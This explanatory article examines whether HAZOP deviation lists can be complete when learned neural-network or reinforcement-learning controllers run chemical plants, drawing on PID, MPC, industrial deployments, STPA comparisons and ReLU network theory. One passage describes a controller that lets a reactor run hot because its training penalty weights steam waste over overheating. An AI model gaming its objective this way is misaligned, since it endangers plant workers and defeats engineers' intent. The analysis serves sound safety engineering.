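# Whether deviation lists for learned process controllers can be complete

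## Deviation lists and learned process controllers

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a small team reviews the design of a process plant section by section, looking for ways the plant could deviate from what its designers intended. The team lists these deviations with their causes, consequences and safeguards, and engineers rely on the list to decide what protection the plant needs. Refineries, gas plants and chemical works have used the method since the 1970s, and Primatech, a process safety consultancy, calls it the most common form of process hazard analysis in the world. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) dates the international standard for HAZOP, IEC 61882, to 2001.

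In recent years, some plants have handed part of their control to software that learned from data or a simulator how to run the process. The HAZOP method was developed around simpler controllers, and whether its deviation lists can still be complete is disputed.

### How a HAZOP forms a deviation

An invented example is a stirred tank in which a liquid reaction gives off heat. It has four valves, for feed, coolant, steam (to warm the contents at start-up) and venting. Twelve instruments measure temperatures, pressures, flows and other quantities. The tank normally runs at 80 °C. It heats up by 1 °C a minute with the coolant valve shut, and by 0.5 °C a minute with the feed valve fully open. With both at once it heats up by 2 °C a minute, which is more than the sum of the two rates. At 120 °C the reaction runs away, producing heat faster than any cooling can remove it. After full cooling starts,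 the temperature rises another 4 °C before it begins to fall, so full cooling has to start below 116 °C.

A HAZOP team for such a plant would have about five to eight members, according to the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011). An independent chair leads the engineers who designed the process, its electrical supply and its instruments, together with the manager who will run it. They work from the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows every pipe, vessel, valve and sensor. They divide the diagram into nodes, each usually a length of pipe or a vessel, and for each node someone explains the design intent, meaning what should flow there, how much and how hot it should be.

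The team then picks a parameter, such as flow or temperature, and combines it with a guide word. Primatech writes this as "Guideword + Parameter = Deviation". There are seven standard guide words. "No", "more" and "less" are self-explanatory. "As well as" means that the intention happens along with something extra, such as a contaminant. "Part of" means that only some of the intention happens, as when one ingredient is missing. "Reverse" covers backflow, and "other than" means that something quite different happens. The team drops pairings that make no sense, such as "no temperature".

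For each deviation that remains, the team asks what could cause it, what the consequences would be and what safeguards already exist. If the safeguards seem inadequate, the minutes record an action and the person responsible for it. A row for the reactor's coolant line, under a conventional controller, might look like this.

| Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
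| Less coolant flow | Pump fails; filter blocks; valve sticks; temperature sensor reads low; controller fault | Reactor warms, by up to 1 °C a minute if flow stops: 100 °C after 20 minutes, runaway after 40 | High-temperature alarm; automatic trip at 100 °C; relief device | Instrument engineer to add a low-flow alarm on the coolant line |

The exercise is finite, and for a plant this small it is short. Four lines and a tank make five nodes. Four parameters (flow, temperature, pressure, composition) and seven guide words give 28 pairings at each node, or 140 in all. Primatech allows two to four hours for a node of medium complexity, so the team would finish in 10 to 20 hours. Larger plants would take longer, and *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* warns of a combinatorial explosion when analysts consider too many deviations or too much detail.

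The sample minutes of the New South Wales Department of Planning list only "Flow controller fault" as the cause of high flow in a feed line. This is enough detail because a conventional controller has few ways to fail. Its output sticks, goes to one end of its range, or follows a bad reading, and the team can work out the consequences without asking in what circumstances the fault would happen.

### The layers of a plant

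The safeguards column lists protections that engineers arrange in layers. The first is the ordinary control system, which holds the plant at its normal conditions. In a large plant this is usually a distributed control system (DCS), a network of computers that operators also use to monitor and adjust the process. Alarms and the operators who respond to them form the next layer. If the trouble continues, a safety instrumented system (SIS) uses separate sensors, logic and valves to bring the plant to a safe state automatically. Each time the SIS has to act is called a demand, and engineers state its reliability as the probability that it fails on a demand. The last layer is relief devices, which open under excess pressure to keep a vessel from bursting.

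On the invented reactor, the SIS trips at 100 °C, closing the feed and opening the coolant fully. If it works at once, the temperature peaks at 104 °C, 16 degrees short of runaway. From 80 °C, the operators have 40 minutes before the trip if only the feed valve is wide open, 20 if only the coolant is shut, and 10 if both have happened.

The layers help only to the extent that they fail independently. In the same sample minutes, the team finds that a faulty level controller could flood a distillation column, and it asks for a high-level alarm independent of that controller. An alarm that relied on the same faulty reading might not sound when the column flooded. The New South Wales Department of Planning also warns that in computerised plants the failure of one input/output card can disable several control and information channels at once. It recommends a separate study of the control and safety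 electronics, sometimes called a CHAZOP, and considers a plant's HAZOP incomplete until that study is done.

A learned controller normally operates in the first layer, where it takes over some or all of the ordinary control system's work and leaves the alarms, the SIS and the relief devices in place.

### What a learned controller is

PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controllers operate most valves in most plants. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes them as dominant in the layer of control that keeps variables at their targets. A PID controller compares one measurement with its target and sums three terms: one for the present error, one for the error accumulated over time and one for how fast the error is changing. If the first term opens a reactor's coolant valve by 5 percentage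 points for each degree above 80 °C, it adds 20 points at 84 °C. Three tuning numbers determine the whole rule, and an engineer can tell from the formula that a hotter reading never makes this loop close the coolant valve.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses an explicit model of the process. At each step, it searches for the sequence of valve moves that the model predicts will give the best result within stated limits. It makes the first move, then solves the problem again with fresh measurements. The model may be wrong, and the search may not finish in time, but the limits are written explicitly in the problem, such as a requirement that the reactor stay below 95 °C.

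A learned controller is one whose rule for setting valves comes from fitting to data or to a simulation. On the invented reactor the rule is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Once a minute it takes the twelve current readings, x, and computes

h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂)

u = s(W₃h₂ + b₃)

The W's are tables of numbers (weights), the b's are lists of offsets, σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each unit, and s squeezes the results into the range 0 to 1. The values in u are the openings of the four valves, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). The first layer has 832 adjustable numbers, the second 4,160 and the last 260, for a total of 5,252, compared with three in a PID loop.

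Training sets those numbers automatically. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, a program tries valve commands in a simulator, receives a penalty defined by the engineer after each one (for straying from 80 °C, say, or for wasting steam) and adjusts the weights to reduce the total. The trained network is quick to run. The reactor's network needs about 5,100 multiplications per decision. By contrast, *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) reports that the optimisation inside MPC remains hard to solve in real time for detailed models of chemical processes, even with networks that approximate it. A network can also fit strongly nonlinear processes, for which the linear models common in MPC work poorly.

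One drawback of this is that limits may be enforced less strictly. In MPC every solution has to satisfy the limit, but in training the limit is often only a penalty or a condition that has to hold on average. Bloor and colleagues note that the standard way of adding constraints to reinforcement learning satisfies them in expectation, which they call "typically insufficient for most engineering systems". For example, if the reactor peaks at 80 °C in 99 runs and at 125 °C in the hundredth, its average peak is 80.45 °C, even though it ran away once. They add that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee that the controlled plant will be stable.

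With separate PID loops, it would usually take two faults to shut the coolant valve and fully open the feed valve, unless the loops shared equipment. The network sets all four valves in one calculation, so a single bad output can do both and cause the 2 °C a minute rise that a team working line by line might never write down.

Some designs keep a conventional loop alongside the network, but that loop is not necessarily a safeguard. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated study of a stirred-tank reactor, a PI controller (a PID without the derivative term) drives the difference between the actual valve opening and the opening the network specifies to zero. Such a loop follows the network even when the network is wrong. The same paper proposes further training on plant data after start-up to correct for an inaccurate simulator.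 A HAZOP team that reviewed the controller before start-up would then have reviewed a slightly different one. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024), the network only adjusts the tuning numbers of a PID structure, which still computes the valve command. This design coped better with disturbances that were absent from training, though the paper showed this only in simulation.

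### Learned controllers in operating plants

Learned controllers already run parts of working plants, though most of the public evidence comes from the companies that sell them. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) says that several coordinated reinforcement learning agents "directly and autonomously control" the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Its engineers trained and evaluated the agents in a simulator they had built, then brought them into service in three phases through the plant's existing control system. *AI agency*, an article in the trade magazine Engineer Live, adds that the existing safety and interlock functions stayed intact. Yokogawa claims initial results of 10 to 15% less amine solvent and steam use and about 5% less power use, but a detailed evaluation was still under way when it announced them. The company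 defines this kind of AI as able to handle, "to a certain extent, situations that it has not previously encountered", and a HAZOP team would want to know how far that ability extends.

The algorithm used at Fadhili is not a neural network, so Fadhili does not show that a neural network can be trusted to control valves. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, who all work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, distinguish the algorithm from "data-sensitive deep learning models" in *Smart control, real impact* (2025) and say that it needs far fewer trials than conventional reinforcement learning. An earlier project with the same algorithm ran for 35 days in 2022 on a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant formally adopted the algorithm after nearly a year of operation.

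In the refining quarterly PTQ (2025), Travis Legrande of Big West Oil and Mitchell McCloud of Imubit describe a deep learning system in use at Big West's Utah refinery. Imubit, which supplied the system, trained a deep neural network on years of plant records to imitate the process, then trained a reinforcement learning controller against that imitation in hundreds of thousands of simulated runs. On the debutaniser, a distillation column that separates light olefins from gasoline, the controller adjusts the heat supplied at the bottom and the temperature of the liquid returning at the top. They report 2% more throughput. Both of their employers had an interest in the project's success, and the article does not describe how the controller behaves when something breaks.

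Controllers of this family mostly adjust setpoints, and conventional loops then move the valves towards them. Tan (2026), also writing for Imubit, says in *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* that the controllers issue new setpoints every few minutes, using one to two hours of plant history as context. Imubit's *Customers and results* claims more than 100 such controllers worldwide, all working within limits set by the site's engineers and all allowing an operator to take over. The invented reactor has no conventional loops between controller and valves, which makes it a harder case than the typical refinery installation. There is a real precedent, however. The Japanese refiner ENEOS (2024) says that the AI system on one of its crude oil units watches 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time, with as many as 930 sensors to monitor. The invented reactor is smaller, with twelve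 measurements and four valves.

All of these are closed-loop systems, meaning the software's output reaches the plant without a person passing it on. Other systems are only advisory. In April 2026 Evonik and Imubit (2026) began a pilot in Singapore whose models give operators and engineers information but do not adjust the plant. At Evonik's sites in Marl and Antwerp, models recommend operating conditions within seconds, and operators review the recommendations before adjusting anything, according to Chemical Processing. Automatic transfer to the control system is still in development. For some projects, it is unclear from public sources whether the system is closed-loop or advisory. WAM (2026), the Emirates news agency, reported a successful trial of "AI-powered autonomous operations" by Borouge and Honeywell in live production without saying whether the software moved any valves.

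When software only advises, an operator has to accept a bad recommendation before it takes effect, so a HAZOP team can treat it much as it treats human error. In closed loop, the software's output is itself a cause of deviations.

### The question

Primatech claims that the standard guide words, applied to process parameters, can generate any conceivable deviation from design intent, although it accepts that teams miss some in practice. If so, the reactor's list can cover every deviation in its coolant, feed, steam and vent, whatever controls the valves. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* that machine learning systems are too complex for HAZOP to be applied directly, and they propose new nodes and guide words for the learned parts. Their example is the camera system of an underwater vehicle, so it does not settle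 the question for process plants, but the same concern applies. A team can easily list "controller shuts the coolant valve" as a cause of less coolant flow, but it is much harder to specify when the network would do so, because the trigger may be a combination of twelve readings, and of the events that led up to them, in which no single reading looks odd. It remains unclear whether a complete deviation list must include those conditions and, if no team can supply them, whether the plant can still be shown to be safe.

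## What it would mean for a deviation list to be complete

A deviation list can be called complete in three senses. It is deviation-complete if every wrong command the controller could give falls under some deviation on the list. It is cause-complete if it also gives every cause of every deviation. For a learned controller, those causes include every triggering condition, which is a combination of measurements and their history for which the controller issues a hazardous command. A list is scenario-complete if it gives every chain of events that ends in harm, with the consequences, including chains that require several deviations at once or in a certain order.

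The coolant line of the invented reactor shows how much these kinds of completeness differ. Its row lists "less coolant flow" as the deviation and "controller fault" among the causes. If the neural network shuts the coolant valve, that row covers the event whatever the reason, so the list is deviation-complete for this error. To make it cause-complete, the team would have to state the readings at which the network shuts the valve. To make it scenario-complete, the team would also have to describe the case in which the network shuts the coolant valve and opens the feed in the same minute, which halves the time before the trip.

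### Counting the wrong commands

Deviation-completeness is easy to reach for one valve. At any moment, some range of openings keeps the reactor within its design intent. Because openings are ordered, a command must fall inside that range, above it or below it. Similarly, a command must come early, late or on time. Three sizes and three timings make nine combinations, only one of which is correct. A team that has considered the other eight has considered every wrong command for that valve, and it can be sure of this without knowing anything about the controller, whether that is a neural network or a PID loop.

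Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, reasoned in the same way about human operators at a Danish chemical plant. They listed ten ways for an action to go wrong: too early, too late, omitted, too much, too little, too long, too short, in the wrong direction, on the wrong object, or the wrong action. They call the list logically complete. It is complete because the last entry covers whatever the other nine leave out. "Other than" has the same role among HAZOP's guide words. But a team can write down a catch-all without having thought of anything specific. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, remark that such guide words are hard to treat adequately.

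A deviation can also be on the list without the team knowing how serious it is. Wu and Lind (2017), in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*, ask whether "less flow" means 70% of the usual flow or 20%. Both cases belong to the same row. If the reactor heats up in proportion to the missing coolant, it warms by 0.3 °C a minute at 70% flow and reaches the 100 °C trip after 67 minutes. At 20% flow, it warms by 0.8 °C a minute and reaches the trip after 25 minutes.

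The number of deviations grows quickly when one controller sets several valves. At a single instant, a late command shows up as a wrong opening, so three states per valve (right, too high, too low) are enough. Four valves then have 3⁴ = 81 joint states, of which 80 are wrong. A single valve is wrong in 8 of these, two valves in 24, three in 32 and all four in 16. A HAZOP team working line by line will list the 8 single-valve deviations but may never list the other 72. It could list them all, since 80 more entries would take about 6 to 11 hours at the pace assumed earlier for the reactor's 140 pairings.

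Sequences of decisions are much harder to cover. The network decides once a minute, so over ten minutes there are 81¹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, possible patterns. A computer that checked a billion patterns a second would need about 385 years. Even this count is coarse, because "too low" covers every opening from fully shut to slightly too low.

However, most of the patterns differ in ways that hardly affect the tank. At the heating rates given for the reactor, it goes from 80 °C to 100 °C within ten minutes only if errors keep the coolant shut and the feed fully open the whole time. Engineers who simulate joint deviations, which a later section covers, rely on many patterns leading to few outcomes. Although 10¹⁹ sequences are too many to list one per row, a short list could still describe what they can all do to the plant.

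### How completeness can be measured

J.R. Taylor of the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark discussed completeness a year before the distillation study, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (1981). He calls completeness a necessity in any hazard identification and asks that the analyst know "just which types of hazards he has found, and which remain uninvestigated". This demand is modest because it concerns types of hazard, and an analyst can meet it while leaving some types uninvestigated, provided he knows which they are. Taylor thought the problem had lacked a theoretical framework until then, and he examined how complete one risk analysis procedure was in practice while a chemical plant was being built and run.

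The 1982 report gives two numerical definitions of completeness: the proportion of potential risk sources that the analysis finds, and the proportion of the actual risk, measured as expected loss, that it finds. The two can differ widely. Suppose a plant has ten risk sources, nine of which cost an average of €1,000 a year each, while the tenth costs €91,000. If a team finds only the first nine, its list is 90% complete by number and 9% complete by loss.

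Either calculation requires the total, which nobody knows. Taylor and colleagues admit that this "to some extent begs the question" and suggest three ways around the problem. Analysts can use a method that is complete within stated limits and compare another method with it. They can check accident reports from similar plants for anything missing from the list. Or they can compare the list with what happens when the plant runs.

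They also wanted to know what proportion of the listed risk sources would prove real, which they called discrimination. Without this measure, a team could make its list complete by noting that everything in the plant may be a threat. Low discrimination has been a problem for software that generates HAZOP rows. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, report that the developers of one automated system judged only about 10 to 30% of its scenarios correct and useful. The proportion would be far lower for a list of all 10¹⁹ command patterns.

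Taylor and colleagues tried their methods on a unit of about 5,000 litres that separated methanol from an organic product in batches. They thought their version of HAZOP "should in principle" give a complete analysis of all plant disturbances, but expected it to be incomplete if the team left out some operating states, or if the causes or consequences became too complicated to list. The team spent a day on the unit's seven volumes (vessels, pumps and sections of pipe that can be closed off) and made 12 changes to the design.

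Next they went through the operating procedure step by step, applying the ten kinds of wrong action to each step, and counted 23 more changes. Many concerned stages of the batch that the HAZOP had not treated separately. A batch plant has many normal states, and the team could not identify them until it had the procedures. A third method, a checklist built from about 2,000 accident reports, took 20 minutes and revealed one more hazard.

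The most serious discovery came at the end of the project, when the team checked the finished plant. A single fault in an output circuit of the programmable controller could open the bottom valve of the distillation kettle at any time, even when the kettle held boiling methanol. This broke the project's rule that no single equipment failure should release liquid. The team had noted the problem in general terms months earlier and changed some interlocks, but the action sheet was ambiguous and nobody solved the problem completely. The plant was still unsafe even though the controller was an ordinary one with a known program and the list had a place for this familiar kind of failure, a wrong command sent to a valve.

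The team had earlier analysed a different design and recorded 9 potential disturbances on the parts that the two plants had in common. For the distillation unit, it used preprinted sheets that listed common causes and left space for others, and it recorded 19. Taylor and colleagues credit the checklist, especially late in a long session when patience runs low. They acknowledge that the second analysis also benefited from the first. Still, the doubling suggests that the length of a cause list depends a good deal on how the team compiles it.

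Rushton and colleagues draw the same distinction between deviations and causes. They consider HAZOP attractive for "the high level of completeness of the deviations considered", which could lead to a similarly complete set of hazards. Whether it does depends on the skill of the leader and the team, who may still fail to recognise a cause or consequence of a deviation they have just discussed. They may get another chance to notice it, because the same chain of events often comes up under several deviations. These conclusions rest on the judgement of experienced observers, not on measurement. The survey, of ten companies operating offshore installations, examined how the companies ran their HAZOPs and did not count missed hazards. It found that some companies recorded only the items that called for action, so nobody can later check from those records what else the team considered.

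In *Ontological Analysis*, Peter Ladkin (2005), a system safety specialist at the University of Bielefeld, reduces completeness to two questions, "Have you thought of everything?" and "If yes, how do you know?", and argues that common methods such as HAZOP cannot answer them. He still considers completeness a reasonable thing to ask for. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2016) found it odd that people call completeness impossible, because, he wrote, any decent method comes with a test of relative completeness.

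The two positions are compatible. A HAZOP team can check that it has applied every guide word to every parameter at every node, which is completeness relative to the method. The team cannot tell from that check whether it has found every cause. Drew Rae, whom Ladkin quotes in the same exchange, says that analysts can settle completeness within a system only if they have a complete causal model of it and keep the model accurate. For the reactor, engineers have the network's weights and can calculate its response to any set of readings, but they have no equally exact description of the tank, the valves and the instruments.

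### The record of ordinary HAZOPs

Critics of HAZOP often say that teams find only about half of the important scenarios. The abstract of *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) gives this figure as a common result of various studies, including some that checked after an incident whether anyone had predicted it. The abstract doesn't name the studies or give the number of incidents, plants or teams, and it is unclear what counted as a prediction. We therefore have only an experienced group's summary to support the figure.

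Even with full counts, a study of this design would not give the share of scenarios that teams find. Accidents are a biased sample, because a team that finds a scenario usually adds safeguards against it. Suppose a plant has 100 equally likely scenarios. The team finds 95, and the safeguards make each of those 19 times less likely. Together, the 95 then cause as many accidents as the 5 that the team missed. Investigators would find that the HAZOP had predicted half the accidents, although the list was 95% complete. The study could also overstate the share, because an investigator who already knows what happened may accept a vague row such as "more pressure" as a prediction of almost any explosion.

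Some practitioners put the figure much higher. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that says it has led many thousands of HAZOPs, claims that a well-run HAZOP finds most scenarios and "nearly all of the major accident scenarios". This requires an expert leader and team, up-to-date drawings and procedures, and study of start-up, shutdown and online maintenance separately from normal running. When clients meet these conditions, the consultancy says, the accidents that do occur can be found in the HAZOP report.

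The consultancy says that most clients do not meet them. It reports that more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited leave out non-continuous modes, and that 70 to 80% of major accidents happen in non-routine modes. If both figures are right, a team that analysed normal running perfectly and ignored everything else would cover only 20 to 30% of major accidents. The low figure and the high one could then both be true, of different HAZOPs. However, the consultancy sells the remedy and publishes no list of the plants behind its percentages.

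Its most useful evidence comes from experiments at several sites, in which two equivalent expert teams studied the same unit separately. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major scenarios that the other found. If the teams had erred independently, the chance that both missed a given major scenario would be about 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. But they worked from the same drawings with the same method, so both are likely to miss a hazard that the drawings do not show. In most industries, two teams that agree have probably also read the same books. The real proportion missed could therefore be much larger than the comparison suggests.

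Wu and Lind hold that nobody can be certain of having identified every hazardous condition, and that a HAZOP describes a plant at one moment, so even a small change can invalidate it. They reproduce a table of 17 sources of constraint, error or omission, many with examples from investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board. Only two concern the choice of deviations, namely leaving out a valid guide word and leaving out a key process variable. The others include drawings that omitted an emergency power supply, chemistry that nobody understood well, a corrosion mechanism the team did not identify, alarms that did not work, and start-up procedures the team never considered. On this evidence, the weak points of HAZOP are its coverage of causes and operating modes and its information about the plant.

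Other reviews reach similar conclusions. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) lists the quality of human imagination, in thinking of failures and tracing how they develop, as one of the remaining difficulties. Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies*, which summarises a 2015 critique by Paul Baybutt, says that HAZOP may be thorough in theory but is unlikely to be in practice. It mentions a lack of guidance on identifying causes, a deceptive sense of security from the method's orderly structure, and the problem of "multiple, compound and repeated deviations". The last problem qualifies the firm's claim that guide words can generate any conceivable deviation, because they may generate each deviation one at a time and still leave the team without a way to handle several together.

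Teams usually leave combinations out on purpose, following a convention of disregarding "double jeopardy", the coincidence of two unrelated failures. A missing pressure trip on a nitrogen compressor and a leaking end lid both contributed to an oil tank explosion described by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). AIChE considers a HAZOP very unlikely to identify such a scenario, because teams do not usually consider double jeopardy.

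The rule of dropping a pair of faults as double jeopardy has a sound basis for conventional control. Suppose one loop on the reactor shuts the coolant valve once in ten years, and a separate loop opens the feed valve fully once in ten years. The trip ends the coolant fault after 20 minutes and the feed fault after 40. If the loops share no equipment, the two faults will overlap about once in 880,000 years. This calculation does not apply to the neural network, which can make both errors in one output, so the rule does not justify dropping the pair.

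### The fertilizer plant comparison

In 2022, Jamal and colleagues published a comparison of HAZOP and a rival method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), on a working plant. The account here comes from *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) by Nancy Leveson of MIT, who developed the theory behind STPA and co-wrote its handbook. STPA analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the plant as a set of controllers, human and automatic, that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe, then work out what could cause that.

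A qualified HAZOP team, led by people with decades of experience, studied the system that removes carbon dioxide from process gas at a fertilizer plant. The team produced 436 actions, most of them about interlocks, alarms, control actions and conditions such as "no flow". Reviewers then checked the results for gaps. However, the team did not identify that the valve supplying seal gas had to shut when the methanator, a reactor that converts leftover carbon oxides into methane, tripped. The missing shut-off contributed to a hydrogen fire after the plant went into operation.

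An STPA team, also unaware of the fire, then analysed the same system using only information from before start-up. Leveson reports that the team anticipated the causes and the corrective actions. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, spent less than half the time and knew the plant less well. According to Leveson, the HAZOP team also gave too little attention to missing or unsafe logic in automatic controllers, to interactions between controllers, and to automation that works in almost every case but fails in one.

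This is good evidence that a careful HAZOP can miss a serious automation hazard, but it does not give a miss rate. The researchers chose a plant where the HAZOP had already missed a hazard that caused an incident, so HAZOP could not have done better than STPA on that hazard. A fair test would include plants chosen without regard to their accident history, and would count the hazards that HAZOP teams found and STPA teams missed. The 436 actions show how much the team found but not how much there was to find, so they do not give a miss rate either. Leveson acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning, and her stake in the result is a reason to wait for comparisons by other researchers.

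For learned controllers, the kind of hazard the HAZOP team missed matters more than how often teams miss hazards. The seal gas valve did not depart from its design intent, because nobody had specified that it should close. A team that looks for departures from the intent can overlook an error in the intent itself. Leveson describes a similar problem at Shell's plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, where a reactor exploded during a restart in 2014. Designers and operators believed that the ethylbenzene used to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and the two reacted. A protection system then closed the gas outlet, as designed, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle. A HAZOP team with the same belief could have listed "more pressure" as a deviation and still left out this cause.

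The penalty used to train a controller is a second statement of intent. If the engineer penalises wasted steam heavily and overheating lightly, the network may let the reactor run hot because that lowers the total penalty. A HAZOP team can still catch this as "higher temperature", so long as it judges the commands against what the plant is supposed to do and not against the penalty.

### Types of failure and single failures

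Conventional HAZOP lists types of failure and has never depended on a team enumerating individual failures. "Valve sticks" covers every occasion on which the valve might stick, for any reason, at any opening and at any time. The preprinted causes on the Danish team's sheets were types, and so was "Flow controller fault" in the New South Wales minutes. Taylor, too, asked analysts to know which types of hazard they had found. Teams generate the types of deviation from guide words, and logic can show that none is missing. They take the types of cause mostly from experience, which the record shows has gaps.

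For the controller itself, the method does assume that failures can be enumerated, because it relies on a conventional loop failing in only a few simple ways. A neural network can produce any combination of valve openings and change it every minute. The type "controller gives a wrong command" still covers every output the network could produce, so the list remains deviation-complete, but the type is now too broad for the team to work out a single consequence from it.

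The list will not be cause-complete in the strict sense because, as the next section explains, no team can write down every triggering condition. That alone does not set learned controllers apart. No HAZOP team has ever listed the exact circumstances in which a sensor will read low or a filter will block, yet engineers have designed adequate protection without them. Someone who argues that learned control defeats HAZOP has to show that the team needs the triggering conditions to choose safeguards. The strongest reason to think so is that a newly trained network has no failure record, whereas engineers can estimate how often valves and sensors fail from the records of many similar ones. The network may also fail in the unusual conditions where correct control matters most.

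## Why the conditions that upset a neural controller cannot be listed

The argument that no HAZOP team can list a neural network's triggering conditions has four premises.

1. A list of causes is complete only if every triggering condition falls under an entry on it.
2. A few parameters determine how a PID loop responds, so engineers who have tested it at some readings can infer its response at the readings in between.
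3. A neural network allows no such inference, so engineers would have to test every combination of readings.
4. There are too many combinations to test.

If all four premises are true, a team can never know that its list of causes is complete. The first premise is less strict than it looks, because an entry can name a type of failure, as "valve sticks" does. A team would not need an entry for each combination of readings if a manageable number of entries could describe the combinations at which the network issues a hazardous command. Whether this is possible depends on how far engineers can generalise from the combinations they have tested.

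### Generalising from tests

Engineers can generalise about a PID loop because its formula is short. The coolant loop described earlier opens the valve by 5 percentage points for each degree above 80 °C. If tests at 84 °C and 90 °C show openings of 20 and 50 points, an engineer can use the formula to predict 35 points at 87 °C without another test. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) compared controllers and found that a PID controller with only three parameters was among the best performers, though MPC with constraints did better. The PID controller's main weaknesses were aggressive control signals and sensitivity to noise, which filtering could reduce. A HAZOP team can enter the noise sensitivity as a single cause, "noisy temperature signal", with a known remedy.

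The inference has limits even for PID. It covers the controller's command but not the plant's response, so a loop that holds the reactor steady at 80 °C may oscillate at 95 °C, where the reaction responds more strongly to temperature. The term for accumulated error also depends on history. If the reactor has been too cold for a long time, this term may keep the coolant valve shut for several minutes after the reactor has become too hot. Engineers call this well-known effect windup and can enter it on a deviation list as one cause.

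Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) contrast software with a bridge in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a report for Britain's nuclear safety advisers. If a bridge survives a load of 10 tonnes, an engineer can often assume that it would survive a lighter one. Software usually has no equivalent of a lighter load, they argue, so success on one input does not guarantee success on another, even one close to it.

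An engineer can't read the reactor's network as easily as the PID formula. The network computes the coolant valve's opening from all twelve readings using 5,252 numbers, and its equations don't require the valve to open further as the temperature rises. The valve might open correctly at 84 °C and at 90 °C but close at 87 °C when the feed is slow and the pressure is high. Training penalises such behaviour only in the conditions it covers.

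### Counting the combinations

If engineers divided the range of each of the twelve measurements into ten levels and tested the network once in every combination, they would need 10¹² tests. At a millisecond each, the tests would take about 32 years.

This figure depends on the millisecond allowed for each command. The network needs only about 5,100 multiplications per decision, so a graphics processor that performs ten trillion a second could compute all 10¹² commands in under nine minutes. Most of the millisecond would go on simulating what the reactor does next, to decide whether the command is hazardous. Ten levels are also very coarse. If the temperature instrument spans 100 °C, each level is 10 °C wide, and a test at 85 °C has to represent every temperature from 80 °C to 90 °C.

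The invented network uses only the current readings, but many learned controllers also use past ones, which makes the number of cells far larger. If the network used the last five samples from each instrument, it would have 60 inputs and 10⁶⁰ cells. A computer that tested a billion billion cells a second would need about 3 × 10³⁴ years to test them all. The refinery controllers that Imubit describes use one to two hours of history, which would mean at least 720 inputs for twelve instruments read once a minute.

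Training covers very little of this space. In *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026), one controller for a simulated stirred reactor trained for 3 million one-minute steps, or 5.7 years of operation. Even if the invented network trained for as long and every step fell in a different cell, it would reach only three cells in every million. That network is also fairly small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, while the networks in the study had two of 256.

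### The regions of a ReLU network

The third premise is too strong as stated, because the mathematics of neural networks allows some inference between tested points. Suppose the fixed nonlinear function σ in the reactor's network is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common choice that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each of the network's 128 hidden units is then either on or off for any set of readings. As long as the same units stay on, the network is a linear formula, apart from the final step that maps its output into the range 0 to 1.

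Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the sets of readings that share an on/off pattern an activation region. They show that these regions are convex, so if two sets of readings lie in a region, every point on the straight line between them does too. Within a region, an engineer can therefore generalise as with a PID loop. The smallest and largest coolant openings occur at the region's corners, even after the squeeze, because it preserves order. The formulas of neighbouring regions agree where the regions meet, so the command never jumps.

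In principle, this makes a complete list possible. For each region, an engineer could write down the inequality that describes the readings at which the coolant valve opens too little. The fourth premise then becomes a claim about the number of regions.

A network with 128 units has at most 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, on/off patterns. Hanin and Rolnick estimate that the average number of regions in practice is at most about Nⁿ/n!, where N is the number of units and n is the number of inputs. For 128 units and 12 inputs, that is about 4 × 10¹⁶, smaller than the maximum by a factor of about 10²². The estimate is so much lower because a large number of regions requires individual units to switch on and off repeatedly as the readings change, and a unit does this only if its input crosses its threshold many times. That takes either very large weights or closely coordinated ones, which are unlikely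 at the start of training and seem hard to learn.

To test this, Hanin and Rolnick gave networks tasks on which many regions should help. They trained one network, with three layers of 32 units, to memorise random labels for random points in a plane. The formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and the network began training with about that many. The number grew by only a small constant factor as the network memorised more, whereas the number of possible patterns is 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

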